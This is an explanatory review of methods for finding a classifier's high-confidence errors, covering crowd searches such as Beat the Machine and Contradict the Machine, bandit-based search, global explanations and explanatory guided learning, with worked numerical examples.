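# Finding a classifier's unknown mistakes by reading a summary of its decision logic

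## Confident mistakes and summaries of a whole model

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. Most classifiers learn from training data, which consists of examples that people have labelled. A classifier usually returns a confidence score with each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that should track how likely the answer is to be right. Some wrong answers have very high scores, so the score gives no reason to check them. Researchers have proposed finding such errors by giving a person a readable summary of how the model decides across all its inputs, letting that person spot what is wrong, and retraining the model on the corrections.

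The score matters because organisations use it to decide what people check. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a common arrangement for yes-or-no decisions. The software accepts every case that scores above an upper threshold, rejects every case below a lower one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. They assume that the score is calibrated, meaning that 95% of all the cases scoring 0.95 really are positive. Among cases with score p, a perfect reviewer then prevents errors in a share min(p, 1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and only 5 in 100 at 0.95. If some group of inputs scores 0.95 but only 60% of them are positive, the reviewer would catch 40 errors in every 100 of those cases. With an upper threshold of 0.9, however, the software would accept them all without review.

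*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how a group of confident mistakes can arise. In its example, the training photographs show only black dogs, and only white and brown cats. A model could learn to use whiskers or nose shape, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the model may well learn to use colour instead. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. This is an unknown unknown, a wrong prediction made with such high confidence that the model's own uncertainty does not reveal it. When confidence is low, the score flags the wrong prediction, which is then called a known unknown.

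The confidence score above which a mistake counts as confident is a matter of choice. Lakkaraju and colleagues used 0.65 in their experiments, a score at which a calibrated model would be wrong about a third of the time. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) objects more generally that even a well-calibrated model makes some confident errors, so finding one may show only that the model performs as expected. On this view, the search should be for regions where errors are more frequent than the scores imply. The white dogs meet this stricter test because the colour rule gets all of them wrong.

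Confident mistakes also cluster among similar inputs, and any search for them depends on this. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, call a region where they cluster a blind spot. They trace blind spots to biased training data, differences between the training data and the inputs met in use, and models too simple for the task. Lakkaraju and colleagues state clustering as an assumption of their method, which groups similar inputs and then searches the groups. A short description such as "white dogs" can pick out a cluster, but no readable summary would help find errors scattered at random.

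Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs remain common. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), a standard confidence score accepted 388 unfamiliar images in an aircraft dataset and 281 in a bird dataset, all at high confidence. An additional check on the evidence for each label rejected 375 of the aircraft images and 189 of the bird images.

### Unknown to the model, or unanticipated by the person

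The word "unknown" has two meanings in this literature. In the definition above it concerns the model's score, while in ordinary speech it means that nobody thought of the mistake. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost use both meanings in *Beat the Machine*. Their example is a filter for web pages with hate speech, and they want to find pages on which the filter is confident and wrong, as well as kinds of hate speech that its builders never considered. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, applies the term to aspects of the world that a system's models do not capture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use it only for what a person does not know. In their example, an engineer receives a model without knowing that it detects knee arthritis from a hospital tag in the X-ray.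 The tag is a spurious feature, an input pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it.

It is safer to keep "unknown unknown" for confident errors and to call a mistake "unanticipated" if the supervisor, the person who inspects the model and supplies corrections, did not have it in mind when the search began. Either can occur without the other. Whoever collected the black-dog photographs could predict the white-dog error before running the model, and the model would still make it with high confidence. Conversely, Attenberg and colleagues report that real pages express hatred of data miners, a target few builders of the hate-speech filter would have thought of. Suppose the filter labels one of these pages harmless with a confidence of 0.55. The page would still go to a reviewer because the confidence is low.

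If participants in an experiment get a hint about the fault, their success shows that they can confirm it but is only weak evidence that they would have found it without the hint.

### Why questions about uncertain cases miss these errors

Labels cost money, so a popular family of methods, called active learning, lets the software choose which examples a person should label. The most common version picks the examples on which the model is least confident. This is sensible for fine-tuning, since a new label near the boundary between two classes is likely to shift that boundary. But it is close to the worst way to find confident errors, because a white dog that scores 0.95 as a cat would be among the last examples picked. Attenberg and colleagues write that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look". *Learning and the Unknown* likewise states that "uncertain is not unknown"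 in its survey of recognition systems that must cope with unfamiliar inputs.

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, showed the effect on artificial data, with 25 small clusters of red points on a grid and blue points everywhere else. After 140 rounds of active learning, the chosen examples were still concentrated around the red clusters that the model already recognised and left other red clusters unexamined. A person who saw only those examples would overestimate the model. Popordanoska et al. call this overestimation narrative bias.

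Checking at random avoids this trap, but finding rare errors this way takes a lot of reading. Attenberg and colleagues calculate that if one web page in a thousand contains hate speech and their filter errs on 5% of each class, a reviewer must read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter missed. The reviewer would also find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged.

### Explanations of one prediction and of the whole model

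A local explanation describes why a model made one prediction. In the loan example from *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023), it might list how much an applicant's job, salary and age each counted towards the decision. A global explanation is a readable summary of how the model decides across all its inputs, such as "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24". Local explanations can expose a bad rule only if somebody asks about a case that reveals it, and the reader has to work out from single decisions how the model behaves in general.

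The most familiar kind of summary is a short list of rules. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) fit rules to the confident predictions of text classifiers. For film reviews, a rule might classify a review as positive if it contains "best" but not "bad". Most readers can quickly think of a counterexample, such as "the best part was the closing credits". Popordanoska and colleagues give a rule from hepatitis data that predicts death for a patient aged 39 to 48 with an alkaline phosphatase reading above 73. They expect a doctor to judge this rule with little effort, but a lay reader could not judge it at all.

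An additive model computes its score as a sum with one term per input, such as score = b + f₁(salary) + f₂(age), and a person can plot each term as a curve. In a hypothetical loan model, the curve for age might climb smoothly, drop sharply at 35, and then recover. Nothing about turning 35 makes someone a worse borrower, so the drop points to an oddity in the data. Because these curves are the model itself, people call it a glass-box model, meaning one simple enough to read directly.

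Another option is to divide the inputs into clusters and show a prototype, or typical member, of each. The earlier paper *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) pairs each prototype with the label the model gives to most of the cluster, and with a description such as "feature 1 is larger than 10 and feature 4 is less than 35". In the pet example, one cluster might have a white chihuahua as its prototype and "cat" as its label.

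The last form of summary lists features that a neural network learned during training. Nobody named these features in advance, so the reader needs some clue to what each one responds to. FIND, a tool that Teso and colleagues review, draws a word cloud for every feature. If a spam filter has a feature that responds mainly to "love", a person can see that it has little to do with spam and switch the feature off.

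### Surrogates and fidelity

Rule lists and clusters are usually surrogates, simple models trained to reproduce a complex model's outputs on many inputs. This training doesn't use the true labels, so a good surrogate also copies the complex model's errors, which is what a person looking for those errors needs. Popordanoska and colleagues define the task as choosing the surrogate g that minimises E[M(h(x), g(x))] + λΩ(g). Here h is the complex model, M penalises disagreement between the two models on an input x, Ω measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how heavily that complexity is penalised. A higher λ gives a shorter summary that matches the complex model less closely.

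The measure of a surrogate's success is fidelity. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik define fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the model. They distinguish it from accuracy, the percentage of test examples answered correctly. On a set of 303 heart-disease cases, their neural network was 84.5% accurate. The decision tree they extracted from it was 81.8% accurate and had a fidelity of 94.1%.

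Those three numbers are enough to estimate how many of the network's errors are missing from the tree. If every patient gets one of two labels, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. They disagree on 5.9% of patients and the network is 2.7 points more accurate, so the network is right and the tree wrong for 4.3% of all patients, and the tree is right and the network wrong for 1.6%. The network errs on 15.5% of patients, so about a tenth of its errors don't appear in the tree. Nearly a quarter of the tree's errors (4.3 points out of 18.2) are not errors the network makes. Teso and colleagues warn about this second group because a person who corrects an artefact of the explanation wastes the effort. The average also doesn't show where the disagreements lie, and a surrogate with 94% fidelity could still be wrong about one small group of patients every time.

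### From the summary to a repaired model

Popordanoska and colleagues describe the full procedure as a loop. The software trains a classifier on the current data, computes a global explanation and shows it to the supervisor, who replies with one or more examples on which the explanation is wrong. The software adds these to the training data and repeats the cycle until the model is good enough or the labeling budget runs out. Other systems accept other kinds of correction, but in all of them four things have to go right for a summary to help someone repair a model.

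First, the summary must show the fault. A rule list for the pet classifier that mentioned only whiskers would not reveal the colour rule. Popordanoska and colleagues concede that a summary may be too rough. A summary can also show a fault that the model does not have. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), on classifiers of network traffic, advises analysts to check a suspicious finding with other explanation methods and additional datasets before attributing it to the model.

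Second, the person must recognise the mistake. Anyone who has seen a white dog can tell that "white or brown means cat" is wrong, but recognising the mistake in the hepatitis rule takes an attentive doctor. Many experiments replace the person with a program that has access to the true labels, so they largely assume that a person would recognise the mistake.

Third, the correction must express the fault. One correctly labelled photograph of a white dog is a weak correction, since the model can fit that photograph and go on using colour everywhere else. A batch of white dogs is stronger. A supervisor may also be able to edit a clause of a rule, switch off a feature or hide an input. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* gives the example of masking the destination port, a number that identifies the service a packet is bound for, before retraining. Some faults cannot be expressed in the form of correction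 a system accepts. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) covers an inspection system for manufactured goods that stores corrections as small patches of images. If a cable's wires are in the wrong arrangement, each patch still looks normal, so no patch can mark the fault.

Fourth, retraining must remove the fault. Attenberg and colleagues caution that adding many of a model's biggest errors to its training data can badly damage the retrained model, much as a few outliers can pull a fitted line away from all the other points. Retraining may also succeed only partly. The model may still call the white dog a cat but with low confidence, which turns an unknown unknown into a known unknown that ordinary review can catch. Fresh data is needed to tell which of these has happened. The cable-inspection system adds corrections to a memory and never retrains,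 but it shows why testing on the images used for correction can mislead. In every product category where corrections did harm, accuracy on that pool of images still rose, while performance on other images got worse. A proper check of the pet classifier would use white dogs that nobody had supplied as corrections. It would also need white cats, to test whether the model now calls every white animal a dog.

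## Crowd workers searching for confident mistakes, with and without the model's rules

People can search for a classifier's confident mistakes without knowing anything about how it decides. The simplest way is to describe a category to them and ask them to find members of it. Attenberg and Provost call this guided learning in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), which was followed by a conference version, *Why label when you can search?* (2010). Attenberg and Provost worked at AdSafe Media, a company that rated web pages so that advertisers could keep their ads away from pornography, hate speech and similar content. In guided learning, unlike in active learning, the person picks the page, using a search engine and what they know about the subject.

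Guided learning suits rare categories. Attenberg and Provost put the share of objectionable pages at between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million, depending on the category. Even at one in 1,000, a labeller would have to check 30,000 random pages to find 30 examples. Active learning also struggles with rare categories, partly because of unknown unknowns. In one experiment, a model had to recognise science posts among newsgroup messages, where other messages outnumbered them about 80 to 1. The software selected the messages the model was least certain about for labelling, while the researchers tracked where the remaining science posts stood in the model's ranking. The model improved quickly and then stalled. It confidently put whole groups of science posts in the other class, and the software selected these posts only after it had used up the less certain messages. Some groups were still confidently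 misclassified even when the model scored very well overall.

Across six collections of text, models generally learned far faster with guided learning, which supplied equal numbers of rare and common examples, than with examples picked by active learning. When common examples outnumbered rare ones 10,000 to 1, neither random sampling nor active learning reliably found a rare example in 10,000 picks. On the newsgroup data, guided learning and active learning gave equal value for money when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. Attenberg and Provost report that in practice, finding several hundred rare pages cost only about twice as much per page as labelling.

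The researchers only simulated the searcher in these experiments, by drawing examples at random from a labelled pool, half from each class. A real person using a search engine may keep finding typical pages, which the model is likely to classify correctly. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge that this could bias their results, and call for tools that steer people away from cases the model already recognises. A searcher who has only a definition of the category cannot tell which cases those are. Explanatory guided learning, a later method, addresses this by showing the searcher a global explanation of the model.

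### Paying workers to beat a filter

In Beat the Machine, Attenberg and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, look for web pages that a filter would get wrong. One filter detected hate speech and another detected adult content. Workers could see how the filter classified the pages they found, but not why.

Such a search is needed because the 20,000 pages mentioned earlier include only 20 hateful ones, and the filter misses just one of them. (Attenberg and colleagues print "95% error rate", but their totals imply 95% accuracy.) Skipping the flagged pages would save little, because about 19,000 pages would remain, with only one hateful page among them. If the category were as rare as one page in 10 million, someone would have to check about 200 million random pages to find each miss by the same filter.

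Several designs failed before one worked. Under the first design, workers earned one cent for every five web addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the filter misclassified. Trusted judges took from a few minutes to a few hours to decide what each page contained, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed workers the filter's classification instantly. Workers found it much easier to submit harmless pages that the filter flagged than hateful pages that it passed, although the researchers wanted the hateful ones. Some workers also cheated by submitting random addresses and insisting each time that the filter was wrong.

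The researchers responded by splitting the job into two tasks. In the first, workers looked only for objectionable pages that the filter passed, and in the second, only for harmless pages that it flagged. In the first task, the software could immediately reject any page that the filter clearly classified as objectionable.

They also tied the bonus to the filter's confidence. An error made with close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned proportionally less. The earlier flat bonus had paid as much for a borderline error as for a confident one. Workers could also earn a small bonus for a page that the filter got right with low confidence, such as a hateful page with a score of 60%.

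Attenberg and colleagues compared the final design with stratified sampling, a standard quality check. They divided the range of confidence scores into equal bands, drew the same number of pages from each, and had people inspect them. This usually finds more errors than a random sample because it includes more cases the filter is unsure about. For adult content, the filter had misclassified 16% of the sampled pages and more than 25% of the pages workers submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%.

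Most of the errors from the sample lay near the boundary between the two classes, whereas a quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the filter had passed as harmless with 100% confidence. If that proportion held for both filters, six or seven of every 100 submissions were errors of this kind.

These percentages somewhat overstate the advantage. Every page in the sample counts towards its error rate, but workers could see the filter's classification before they submitted a page, and pages they looked up and then dropped don't count. The comparison is per page submitted, not per hour of work. Still, most of the confident errors were of a kind that rarely appeared in the sample.

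The researchers also tested whether the errors the workers found were isolated. They trained a new classifier on the pages the filter had misclassified, to separate the objectionable ones from the harmless ones. It did fairly well on pages held back from its training, which would be unlikely if the errors had nothing in common. It did poorly on the errors found by stratified sampling, and a classifier trained on those errors did poorly on the ones the workers found. Attenberg and colleagues conclude that the workers had uncovered whole regions where the filter failed. Some of the similarity may have come from how the workers searched, since people who type similar words into a search engine will submit similar pages.

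Ipeirotis later described a more specialised use of the idea to the NYU Center for Data Science. Independent financial analysts were inventing cases of misconduct that a detection system might not anticipate, because its data covered only misconduct that somebody had already caught. The analysts relied on their expertise instead of information about the model. In Beat the Machine, a worker could at least learn by trial and error. For example, Attenberg and colleagues mention real pages that express hatred of dwarves. A worker who saw the filter let one through could try similar pages, but would have to guess which shared feature made the filter fail.

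### Searching groups of confident predictions

Lakkaraju and colleagues used an algorithm to do the searching, and people only supplied labels. Their method treats the classifier as a black box that returns a label and a confidence score. The user picks a critical class, one for which false positives are harmful. The algorithm then searches among all the unlabelled inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to that class. In the pet example from earlier, the critical class is "cat", and the algorithm looks for dogs among the confident "cats".

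The first step divides these inputs into groups with readable descriptions. Software lists combinations of feature values that occur often in the data, and each combination is a candidate description. It scores a candidate by five quantities:

- how far the inputs it covers lie from their own average;
- how far they lie from the averages of other candidates;
- the same two distances for the confidence scores;
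- the number of conditions in the description.

A good candidate covers inputs that are alike in features and confidence, differ from other groups, and fit a short description. The algorithm repeatedly takes the candidate that covers the most uncovered inputs relative to its penalty, until it has covered every input.

The second step decides which group to ask about next. Each query has the utility

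u(x) = 1[o(x) ≠ c] − γ · cost(x).

Here o(x) is the true label, c is the critical class, and the first term equals 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. The cost lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets its weight. Lakkaraju and colleagues set γ to 0.2 and gave every image a cost of 1, so a query that revealed a dog scored 0.8 and one that revealed a cat scored −0.2. For text, the cost rose with length.

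Choosing among the groups is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm first asks about one input from each group. After that, it picks the group i with the highest value of ū(i) + b(i), where ū(i) is the average utility so far and b(i) is a bonus for uncertainty:

b(i) = √(2 log N / N(i)).

N(i) is the number of queries made in group i, and N is the total across all groups. After 100 queries, the bonus is about 1.5 for a group with 4 queries and 0.5 for one with 40, ignoring the adjustment described next. A group with few queries therefore gets another try even if its first results were poor.

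The adjustment is necessary because the algorithm never queries the same input twice, so it can use up the errors in a group. It gives an old result less weight as the number of unqueried inputs in the group falls. If a group had 40 unqueried inputs when a result came in and has 20 now, the result gets half its original weight. If the algorithm has queried nothing in that group since, the result keeps its full weight.

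In an experiment with 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, the researchers trained the classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The groups that the bandit algorithm searched included white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. As intended, it queried both groups of dogs often and the white cats seldom, and it moved on to other groups once no chihuahuas were left. When allowed to query 20% of the confident predictions, it came closer to the utility of an ideal search than did random selection, a search of the least confident predictions, or two methods that looked for inputs unlike the training data. The labels came from the dataset, so the experiment does not show how well people would label the pictures.

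The method assumes that errors cluster, and it also needs recorded features that can separate errors from correct predictions. If the features of a pet picture included only colour, white dogs and white cats would have the same description, and the algorithm could do no better within that group than choose pictures to label at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues also caution that the classifier may have labelled inputs with similar features and confidence for different reasons. Their descriptions show which inputs are in a group, and any conclusion about the model's logic is a further inference. The person who labels an input doesn't need to see the description.

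Bansal and Weld object to the utility formula because it rewards every error equally. A search that finds a dense group of errors does best by staying there, even if each new error teaches nobody anything. In their own test on cat and dog pictures, an ideal bandit policy returned five very similar images first, mostly of mackerel tabby cats near what looked like a cage. They propose scoring a set of discovered errors S by how well it covers all the confident predictions:

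U = Σₓ confidence(x) · max₍q in S₎ similarity(x, q).

Each input x counts as explained to the extent that it resembles the nearest discovered error. If similarity runs from 0 to 1 and one discovered white dog has a similarity of 0.9 to the other white dogs, a second white dog can add at most 0.1 for each of them, before weighting by confidence. An error in a different region can add much more. Errors also score higher in regions with many inputs, where a classifier is likely to fail more often in use.

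### Giving workers a rule to contradict

Vandenhof and Law combined the two approaches in Contradict the Machine. An algorithm chooses where to look, as in the bandit method, and workers can supply their own examples of the model's errors, as in Beat the Machine. Its main addition is to show workers a rule that approximates the model's logic.

To learn the rules, the software labels each input 1 if the model assigns it to the critical class with high confidence, and 0 otherwise. It then fits a decision tree to separate the 1s from the 0s. Each branch that ends in a 1 gives a rule, which lists words that must be present or absent. The film-review rule quoted earlier, which requires "best" and excludes "bad", has this form. A limit on the number of conditions keeps the rules short. At most one rule covers any given text.

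A worker receives a rule and a text that fits it, which the model has confidently placed in the critical class. There are three possible actions:

1. *Identify.* If the text does not belong to the critical class, the worker reports it. The model has made a confident error on an existing text.
2. *Modify.* If the model is right, the worker tries to rewrite the text so that it no longer belongs to the critical class but still fits the rule.
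3. *Reject.* If the worker can't think of such a change, they reject the text.

Suppose the text is a favourable review that calls a film "the best comedy of the year". A worker might change it to "the best comedy of the year, if you enjoy staring at a wall". The review is now negative but still contains "best" and lacks "bad". The interface shows whether the worker has met both requirements. The new text is an unknown unknown only if the model confidently classifies it as positive, which the rule cannot guarantee because it only approximates the model's logic.

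The software has to estimate which rule will produce the most errors for the effort. For each rule it tracks three things: how often a text is already an error, how often workers reject, and how often a modified text fools the model. If a is the chance that a text is already an error, r the chance that a worker rejects a correctly classified one, and m the chance that a modification succeeds, then a query finds an error with probability

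a + (1 − a)(1 − r)m.

With a = 0.1, r = 0.2 and m = 0.5, this comes to 0.46. The existing texts contribute 0.1, and the workers' changes contribute the other 0.36. The expected utility is this total minus the cost of the worker's action, which depends on which of the three they take.

The estimates for a and m start out uncertain, so the software represents each as a probability distribution and uses Thompson sampling to choose rules. Before each query, it draws one value at random from each distribution, computes every rule's utility from those values, and picks the rule with the highest utility. A rule with few trials has wide distributions, so it will sometimes get a high draw and be tried again, while a rule that has failed many times rarely will.

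Vandenhof and Law tested Contradict the Machine with workers on Mechanical Turk and three collections of text: 10,000 film reviews, 500,000 reviews of food sold on Amazon, and 5,000 text messages, some of them spam. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word in the text and ignores word order. The total utility of Contradict the Machine was higher than that of the bandit method from Lakkaraju and colleagues by 67.5% on the film reviews, 32.1% on the food reviews and 68.5% on the text messages. This total includes many errors from workers and many from the existing texts. The longer paper on the method, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, also reports more efficient discovery on three datasets.

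Utility subtracts costs, so a percentage gain in utility can differ from the gain in errors found. Suppose both methods spend 20 units on workers. If the bandit method finds 60 errors, its utility is 40. To reach a utility of 67, which is 67.5% higher, the other method would need to find 87 errors, only 45% more. The formula also gives one full unit for each error, however similar it is to earlier ones, so ten reviews with the same sarcastic ending would count as ten discoveries. Bansal and Weld's objection therefore applies here too.

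### How much the rules helped

The comparison with the bandit method can't isolate the effect of the rules, because that method can reveal errors only among existing texts, while workers in Contradict the Machine can also write new ones. Vandenhof and Law therefore ran a version in which workers saw no rule and didn't have to satisfy one. They report that rules "vastly improve performance" on the food reviews and the text messages, but give no figure for the improvement. The rules brought no such benefit on the film reviews.

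They attribute the exception to the quality of the film-review rules, which had a precision of only 60.7%. Precision here probably means the share of texts fitting a rule that the model classifies as positive with high confidence. If so, about 39 of every 100 reviews that fit a rule would get some other result from the model, and a worker could follow the instructions and still produce nothing useful. For example, "the best thing about this dull, tedious film is that it ends" contradicts the rule about "best" and "bad". But a logistic regression may have learned strong negative weights for "dull" and "tedious". It would then classify the review correctly, and the worker would have found a fault in the rule, not in the model.

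This explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to confirm it. Vandenhof and Law give no precision for the other two sets of rules, and the datasets also differ in length, vocabulary and subject. A more direct test would use one classifier and vary the precision of its rules.

On the film reviews, Contradict the Machine beat the bandit method by 67.5%, nearly its largest gain, even though the rules made no great difference there. Most of that advantage probably came from letting workers rewrite texts. On the food reviews, where the rules helped greatly, the gain was only 32.1%. The three gains over the bandit method are therefore a poor measure of the value of showing people a model's logic. The evidence for that value comes from comparing results with and without the rules.

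Even this comparison doesn't show why the rules helped. A rule gives the worker information about the model, but it also restricts what the worker may write. A worker who must keep "best" and avoid "bad" will tend to stay close to texts that the model confidently calls positive, even without understanding that the rule describes a model. A worker without a rule may replace "best" with "worst", which the model will probably get right. To separate the two effects, an experiment could enforce the restriction without explaining where it came from. It could also show workers the model's live classification, as Beat the Machine did, and test whether a rule adds anything to trial and error. Vandenhof and Law list neither condition among their baselines.

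Having rules mattered more than choosing them carefully. A version that picked rules at random achieved about the same utility as one that used Thompson sampling, so a plain list of rules may do nearly as well in practice as one ordered by an algorithm. The result could also mean that the rules in these experiments were about equally productive, which would have left the algorithm little to learn.

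The researchers had also planted the blind spots. They grouped the training texts into clusters, discarded one cluster, and balanced the classes, so that the classifier would make enough confident errors to find. Lakkaraju and colleagues had similarly removed groups of examples from their film reviews and pet pictures. Planted gaps make methods easier to compare, but they may be larger and more clearly defined than the gaps in ordinary training data. The workers received rules but no description of the missing cluster, so they relied less on a hint than they might have. However, the reported totals do not separate errors caused by the missing cluster from other confident errors.

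### Images, and what to do with the errors

In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini argue that methods that ask people to create examples are hard to apply to images. A sentence can be rewritten in seconds, but few crowd workers could alter a photograph so that it shows a different animal and still fits a rule. Han, Dong and Demartini also consider searching the web for suitable images hard to scale. People can still search an existing collection. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public challenge in 2020 that rewarded participants for finding images in the Open Images dataset that leading classifiers got wrong.

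Vandenhof and Law tested whether people could find errors, but did not retrain the classifier on what they found. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest retraining, and also a simpler remedy that uses their readable groups. An organisation could stop the model from answering whenever an input falls into a group with known errors. This would avoid the errors in that group without retraining the model, but would also withhold its correct answers there.

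Han and colleagues did retrain their classifier. They took photographs of six kinds of object and first trained it on only three of them. One of its errors was to label an aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. To find such errors, they extracted the nouns from captions that people had already written for the photographs. For each confident prediction, software ranked the other photographs by similarity, once using the classifier's features and once using the captions. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the first ranking might put birds at the top and the second might put other aeroplanes there. The software picked the photographs for which the two rankings agreed least, added them to the training data with correct labels, and repeated the process.

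Retraining improved the classifier's predictions and lowered its confidence on many of the remaining errors, which turned them into known unknowns. The caption writers described only what they saw in the photographs and had no rules or other summary of the classifier. The result therefore supports retraining on discovered errors but gives no evidence about whether a summary helps people discover them.

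## Explanatory guided learning: how the loop works

In explanatory guided learning, the loop described earlier, a person reads a global explanation and supplies examples that contradict it. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso proposed it in 2020 to fix a weakness in explanatory active learning, an older method in which the software chooses the examples.

### Explanatory active learning

In ordinary active learning, the person who supplies the labels learns nothing about the model. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting show that person the model's prediction and a local explanation for each example, and let them correct both. Their program, CAIPI, gets its explanations from LIME, a tool that makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights show which parts of the input, such as the words in a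 document, pushed the prediction one way or the other. The weighted sum is also a surrogate, but it only has to imitate the model near one input.

If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, they supply the correct label. The new case is a correct prediction with a bad explanation. For example, the pet classifier from earlier might label a white cat "cat" because of its colour. The person marks colour as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds copies of the photograph to the training data, each still labelled "cat" but with the colour changed at random. Colour then stops separating cats from dogs in the training data, so the model has to use other features.

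Teso and Kersting tested such corrections on 70,000 pictures of clothing, using a program to supply all the corrections. Each picture had a small patch in one corner whose shade indicated the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly without corrections, 82% with one corrective copy of each training picture, and 86% with five.

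Seventeen students took part in a test of whether explanations affect trust. They watched a model learn to classify tiny black-and-white images, where the correct rule was that both top corners are white. Each session had five rounds, and the model was wrong in the first three and right in the last two. Without explanations, 6 of the 17 believed the model had learned the correct rule. When the explanations highlighted the two top corners from the fourth round on, 11 believed it. When the explanations never consistently highlighted those corners, only 2 did, although the predictions were the same.

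The explanations therefore moved the students' beliefs in the right direction. But those beliefs rested on five images presented as the model's choice. If the model had failed on some other kind of image, the students would have seen the same screens.

### Measuring narrative bias

Popordanoska and colleagues call the series of queries, predictions and explanations a narrative. They define its bias as

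NB = (1/T) Σₜ Lₜ(xₜ) − R_T.

T is the number of rounds so far, and xₜ is the example chosen in round t. Lₜ(xₜ) is the loss on that example, the penalty for the model's answer in that round. R_T is the latest model's average loss over all the inputs it could meet. The formula subtracts the errors the model actually makes from the errors the person saw, so a negative value means the model looked better than it is. Popordanoska and colleagues use a score in their experiments for which higher is better, so there a positive value means the same thing.

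The artificial data described earlier has 941 blue points and 100 red points, and the red points lie in 25 clusters of about four each. Suppose that after many queries the model recognises 5 clusters and labels everything else blue. It then misses 80 of the 100 red points. If the loss gives both colours equal weight, the true risk is (0.80 + 0)/2 = 0.40. Suppose also that most of the queries lay around the 5 known clusters, and that the person saw errors on 10% of the queries for each colour. The narrative bias is then 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30.

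But if every point counts the same, the model errs on only 80 of 1,041 points, or 7.7%. The bias is then 0.10 − 0.077 = 0.023, which is positive, so by this formula there is no overselling. The result depends on how much weight a missed rare case gets, and Popordanoska and colleagues stress that the problem is worst when unknown unknowns have serious consequences.

The formula also weights every round equally, which people may not do. In the session without explanations, the students saw three errors in five rounds, an average loss of 0.6. Yet 11 of the 17 said the model had eventually learned to classify images correctly. They probably gave more weight to the last two rounds. If so, a model that starts badly and then does well on its own queries can mislead people more than the formula suggests.

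Local explanations can still reveal some confident mistakes. The pet classifier uses colour everywhere, so an explanation of almost any prediction could expose the colour rule. Narrative bias is most harmful when a fault is confined to a region where the software selects no queries, like the unknown red clusters. Choosing queries that are typical of the data as well as uncertain doesn't help there, because the red clusters are no denser than the points around them.

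A random labelled sample would be a simpler way to detect overselling. A sample of 100 points from the artificial data would contain about 8 of the 80 missed red points. In their earlier paper, Popordanoska and colleagues reply that a held-out test set doesn't give the same information as a global explanation. A test set measures how often the model is wrong, while a good summary also describes where it is wrong, which a person needs to know to choose corrections.

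### The summary in each round

In each round, the software fits a classifier h and summarises it as a global explanation g. It shows g as text or pictures, with each rule next to the examples it covers and the label it gives them. It then adds the supervisor's counterexamples to the training set and fits the classifier again.

The software chooses the summary g that minimises the sum given earlier, E[M(h(x), g(x))] + λΩ(g), which is the average disagreement between the model h and the summary plus a penalty for the summary's complexity. It estimates the disagreement by running h and g on unlabelled examples. Suppose that M counts disagreements and Ω counts rules. Adding a rule for one red cluster removes about 4 disagreements among the 1,041 points, which lowers the first term by 0.0038. The rule is worth including if λ is 0.002. If λ is 0.01, the software leaves it out, and the summary describes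 the cluster as blue even if the model labels it correctly. The summary would likewise omit a pocket of four blue points that the model wrongly labels red, so the supervisor would not see the error and object to it.

The supervisor never sees the model's predictions, so some corrections will address errors that are in the summary but not in the model. Running the model on each new example before adding it would catch these, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

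### One round on the red and blue points

Suppose the training set has ten examples, and the three red ones come from three different clusters. The model is a support vector machine, which here labels a new point by its similarity to the training points. After training, it labels points near those three examples red and all others blue.

An accurate summary needs four rules. Three each label a small square red, and the last is "otherwise blue". The fourth rule covers about 1,029 points, of which 88 are red. A supervisor who knows where the red points are can see that this rule is wrong. They pick a point from one of the 22 missing clusters, a red point that the model had confidently labelled blue. After refitting, the model labels the area around that point red, the summary gains a fifth rule, and about 84 red points remain under "otherwise blue".

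In this round, active learning would have picked a point at the edge of a cluster the model already recognised. Guided learning, where the searcher knows only the category, would do well at first, since most red points would be in clusters the model did not yet recognise. But once the model recognised 20 clusters, four out of five red points picked at random would come from those 20, which a supervisor with the summary could skip.

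A supervisor who gives one example per round needs at least 22 rounds to reach every missing cluster. They could instead send one point from each cluster in a single reply. Popordanoska and colleagues consider sending such batches the most natural way to use the method.

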